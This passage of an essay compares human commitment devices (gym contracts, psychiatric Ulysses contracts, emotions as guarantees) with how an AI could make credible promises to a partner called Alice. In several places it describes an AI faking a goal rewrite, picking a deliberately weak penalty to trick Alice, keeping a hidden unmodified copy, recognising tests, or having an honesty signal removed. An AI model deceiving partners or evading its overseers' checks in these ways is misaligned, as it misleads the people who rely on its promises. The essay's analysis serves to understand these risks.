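Around a third of members accepted a contract to exercise less, and those who did were more likely than others to accept one to exercise more. Carrera and colleagues conclude that many people accept such contracts because they misjudge what the contract is worth or tend to say yes to an offer. When the researchers told members how often they had been to the gym, and that members usually overestimate this, demand for the contracts to exercise more fell by about 8 percentage points. The contracts did work as incentives, since members randomly assigned to the 12-visit condition made about 3.5 more visits. But in the researchers' model, the people who chose the contracts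 lost between $8 and $19 each on average, and a simple payment per visit would have produced the same extra exercise more efficiently.

These results come from one gym, and the estimated losses depend on the model. Still, strong demand and uneven results appear elsewhere. J-PAL (2021) found that more than 20% of people accepted each of 21 commitment savings products, though they didn't always use them. In Peru, Favara (2026), in *When choice matters*, found high demand for precommitment to healthy food but warned that the effects could differ between people. Carrera and colleagues' own list of 33 studies suggests that acceptance depends on what people stand to lose. On average, 22% of people accepted contracts that put their own money at risk, and 47% accepted contracts that risked money the researchers had given them.

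### When an earlier self overrules a later one

The savers and smokers could always give up and accept the penalty. Psychiatry has a device closer to Ulysses' ropes. During a manic episode, someone with bipolar disorder may refuse treatment they would have wanted when well. In a self-binding directive, often called a Ulysses contract, they instruct clinicians in advance to treat them even if they object at the time. Dutch law has recognised such directives since 2008.

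Gergel and colleagues (2021) surveyed people in the UK who said they had bipolar disorder, and 82% of the 565 who explained their views favoured the idea. Most of these supporters said their thinking became distorted when they were ill. The respondents chose to take part, so the figure may not represent patients in general.

The dispute is over why the earlier instruction should count for more than the later refusal. Doctors usually ask whether the patient can still make the decision competently, and follow the earlier instruction if not. But a person in the early stages of mania, when treatment would prevent the most harm, can often explain the options and their consequences well. Supporters therefore appeal to the patient's own values, arguing that the well person knows the illness from experience and has said which of their later wishes they disown. Critics such as the legal scholar Rebecca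 Dresser, who wrote about Ulysses contracts in the 1980s, doubt that an earlier choice is enough to justify forcing treatment on someone who objects now.

Thomas Schelling described a case in which illness doesn't help settle which of a person's conflicting wishes should count. A woman asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthetic during the birth even if she begs for it, and then she does beg for it. She was calm when she gave the instruction but had no pain to judge by, and now she feels the pain but can think of little else. It isn't obvious which request the obstetrician should follow.

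An AI that adopted a fixed rule without changing its goal would be like the bound patient, because after Alice's move it would want to be free of the rule. If it had rewritten its goal instead, it would not want to break the promise, so there would be no refusal to override. That makes the promise more secure, but it also removes a source of evidence about whether the change was right. A patient who recovers can say whether the treatment was right and can withdraw the directive while well. A rewritten AI would judge the rewrite by its new goal and approve of it even if it had been a mistake, so its overseers would learn little by asking whether it was content.

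The patient also signs the directive for their own benefit, so nobody else loses a right if the patient cancels it while well. The AI makes its promise to Alice, who has acted on it, so she would still have a claim to her reward even if the AI's later self had the better judgement.

### Anger, guilt and honour as guarantees

Some economists think evolution has already given people something like a rewrite of their goals. Jack Hirshleifer (1987), in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, argued that emotions can make people carry out promises and threats that they would abandon if they calculated coolly. He distinguished affection, which doesn't depend on what the other person has just done, from anger and gratitude, which do.

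Affection and gratitude would both make the AI in the promise game reward Alice. Cheating gains it 2 points and takes 3 from her, so affection would be enough if the AI valued each of her points at more than 2/3 of one of its own. If being cheated left her at −5, a weight above 1/4 would be enough, because affection, unlike a fixed penalty, responds to how much she stands to lose. But an affectionate AI might also reward Alice after she had played Mean, if she asked for the reward and needed it badly. Gratitude would add more than 2 points to the value of rewarding her, but only if she had played Nice.

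Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can act as commitment devices. Suppose a thief is thinking of stealing a $200 briefcase, and its owner would lose $300 in earnings by going to court to recover it. An owner who cares only about money won't go to court, and a thief who knows this can steal the briefcase safely. But if the thief knows that the owner has a hot temper and will go to court anyway, he will leave the briefcase alone. Guilt can make promises credible in the same way. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating won't want to cheat even when nobody could find out, which makes them a valuable partner if others can recognize this trait.

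Frank argues that others can tell what a person feels because emotions show on the body. People blush, their voices change, and some facial expressions use muscles that few people can move at will. These signs probably began as by-products of emotion rather than as signals, since nobody would at first have known what they meant. That would explain why they are hard to produce without the emotion.

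Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) tested whether a short conversation lets people predict who will cooperate. Students talked in small groups for half an hour, then played a one-off prisoner's dilemma in private and predicted what the others would do. Roughly a quarter of the students cheated, compared with a little over half of those whom others expected to cheat. Of those expected to cooperate, about 80% did. The students were therefore better than chance at spotting cheats, but far from reliable.

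Whether Alice's impression of people helps her depends on what she could lose. Even the people whom others expected to cheat cooperated more than 40% of the time. That is above her usual threshold of 1/3, so she would trust people whatever her impression of them. With the higher threshold of 3/4, she would trust people who made a good impression and refuse the rest.

The theory's main weakness is mimicry. A person who could look sincere without feeling guilt could win others' trust and then cheat them, as an AI could by faking a rewrite. Frank accepted that some mimics would survive. When mimics are rare, people stop looking closely and mimics do well. As mimics become common, people look more carefully and mimics do worse. The population settles into a mix of honest people and mimics, much as Alice's random checks left a tenth of AIs faking their rewrites. On this account, people who look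 honest are more likely to keep their promises, but some will still break them.

People also seem to be poor at spotting lies from strangers. Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined many experiments and found that people distinguished lies from truths correctly about 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Defenders of Frank's theory can answer that judging a person's character after a long conversation is easier than judging a single statement. But if people need long acquaintance to judge each other, the emotions may benefit people mainly through reputation, as *If Anyone Builds It* argues about honour, and their visible signs would help only a little. It is hard to test the two accounts against each other with one-off games, because an emotion that evolved in small groups would probably still operate in a laboratory.

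Emotions are also imprecise. Anger can outlast the offence or be directed at the wrong person, and a feud can continue after both families would be better off stopping. There is no reason to expect evolution to have matched the strength of an emotion to any particular deal.

Language models write fluently about guilt and loyalty, but they learned to do so from text that people wrote. A person's blush and guilt share a cause, whereas training can shape a model's words and conduct separately. Baines and colleagues' model still said it preferred the rules after its behaviour had turned towards profit. A closer counterpart to a blush would be a pattern in the network's internal activity that accompanied an intention to cheat and that nobody had tried to train away. Once partners began to rely on such a pattern, anyone who wanted an AI to pass as honest would have a reason to remove it.

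### Which findings carry over to an AI

The savers, smokers and gym members were trying to control their own later selves, and their commitment devices could have worked in secret. The AI in the promise game has no weakness of will and needs a commitment only to persuade Alice. The rates at which people accept commitments are therefore almost no evidence of how often an AI would want one. Elster later saw a similar difference in politics. He had compared constitutions to Ulysses's ropes, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he argued that the people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others.

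John's savers lost money themselves when they chose penalties that were too small, but an AI that does so can harm Alice instead, because its commitment is meant to influence her. Suppose the AI accepts an outside penalty of 1.5 points for cheating. It then gets 6.5 by cheating and 6 by paying, so it will cheat. If Alice sees that the penalty is too small, she plays Mean and the AI gets 2. But if she takes any penalty as a sign of good faith, she plays Nice, and the AI does better than an honest one would. An AI could therefore choose a weak penalty deliberately to trick her, whereas the savers chose theirs by mistake. This is also easier to prevent, since Alice has every reason to insist on a larger penalty, and nobody was negotiating on behalf of the savers' later selves.

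The finding that people misjudge their future behaviour probably applies to AI too, because an AI planning a rewrite has to predict how a changed network will act, and the fine-tuning experiments produced many surprises. Unlike a saver, an AI could try the rewrite on a copy first. John suggests that people may fail to learn from experience partly because they have seen how they save without a commitment but not with one. An AI could put a rewritten copy through thousands of tempting deals and increase the penalty until the copy stopped cheating, though this would work only if the copy didn't recognise the tests. But copying also creates the danger of a hidden unmodified copy, which people don't have to worry about.

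Carrera and colleagues' method would also be worth borrowing. Before treating an AI's request to have its goals rewritten as a considered choice, a developer could offer it the opposite rewrite, in different words and on a different day. If the AI agreed to both, it would be showing compliance, and the developer would learn little about what it wanted.

In principle, an AI could bind itself more precisely than a person can. Human devices tend to restrict too much. Disulfiram can react to the alcohol in mouthwash or a sauce, and a locked account keeps out a client with a good reason that isn't on the bank's list. A rewritten score could apply to Alice's reward and nothing else. But with present methods, a trained change may affect unrelated behaviour as much as a person's anger does, although the developer can at least look for side effects before anyone relies on it.

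The smoking experiment's most encouraging result was that people were still not smoking six months after the penalty had ended. That result depends on people getting used to going without cigarettes, which lets an outside penalty gradually change what they want. An AI with fixed weights would go back to cheating as soon as the penalty ended, unless someone trained it on its record of kept promises. An AI's commitment can also be reversed more completely. Someone who leaves a religious order after twenty years can't go back to being the person who joined it, but an AI can be restored from a stored copy of its earlier weights.

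It is harder to compare how visible human and AI commitments are. Other people can see a signed contract or hear a vow, but they must guess at the feelings behind it from the person's face and past conduct. An AI's developer can inspect even the weights behind its promise, but they are hard to interpret.

Most of the human commitment devices that held depended on other people. The crew tied the ropes, the bank kept the money, and a nurse or partner watched the patient swallow the pill. Schelling likewise counted the right to be sued among a company's advantages, since nobody would lend to a borrower whom no court could force to repay. An AI can't be sued, so an injured party would have to sue its owner or developer. Alice still depends on whoever has custody of the weights, even though a rewrite is attractive partly because it seems to bind an agent without involving anyone else.

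John's experiment suggests how a custodian could earn Alice's trust. Many people in the area distrusted banks, and if the bank had kept the penalties, it would have seemed to want people to default. So the money went to charity. A developer that held an AI's weights could likewise sign away in advance any proceeds from cheating Alice.
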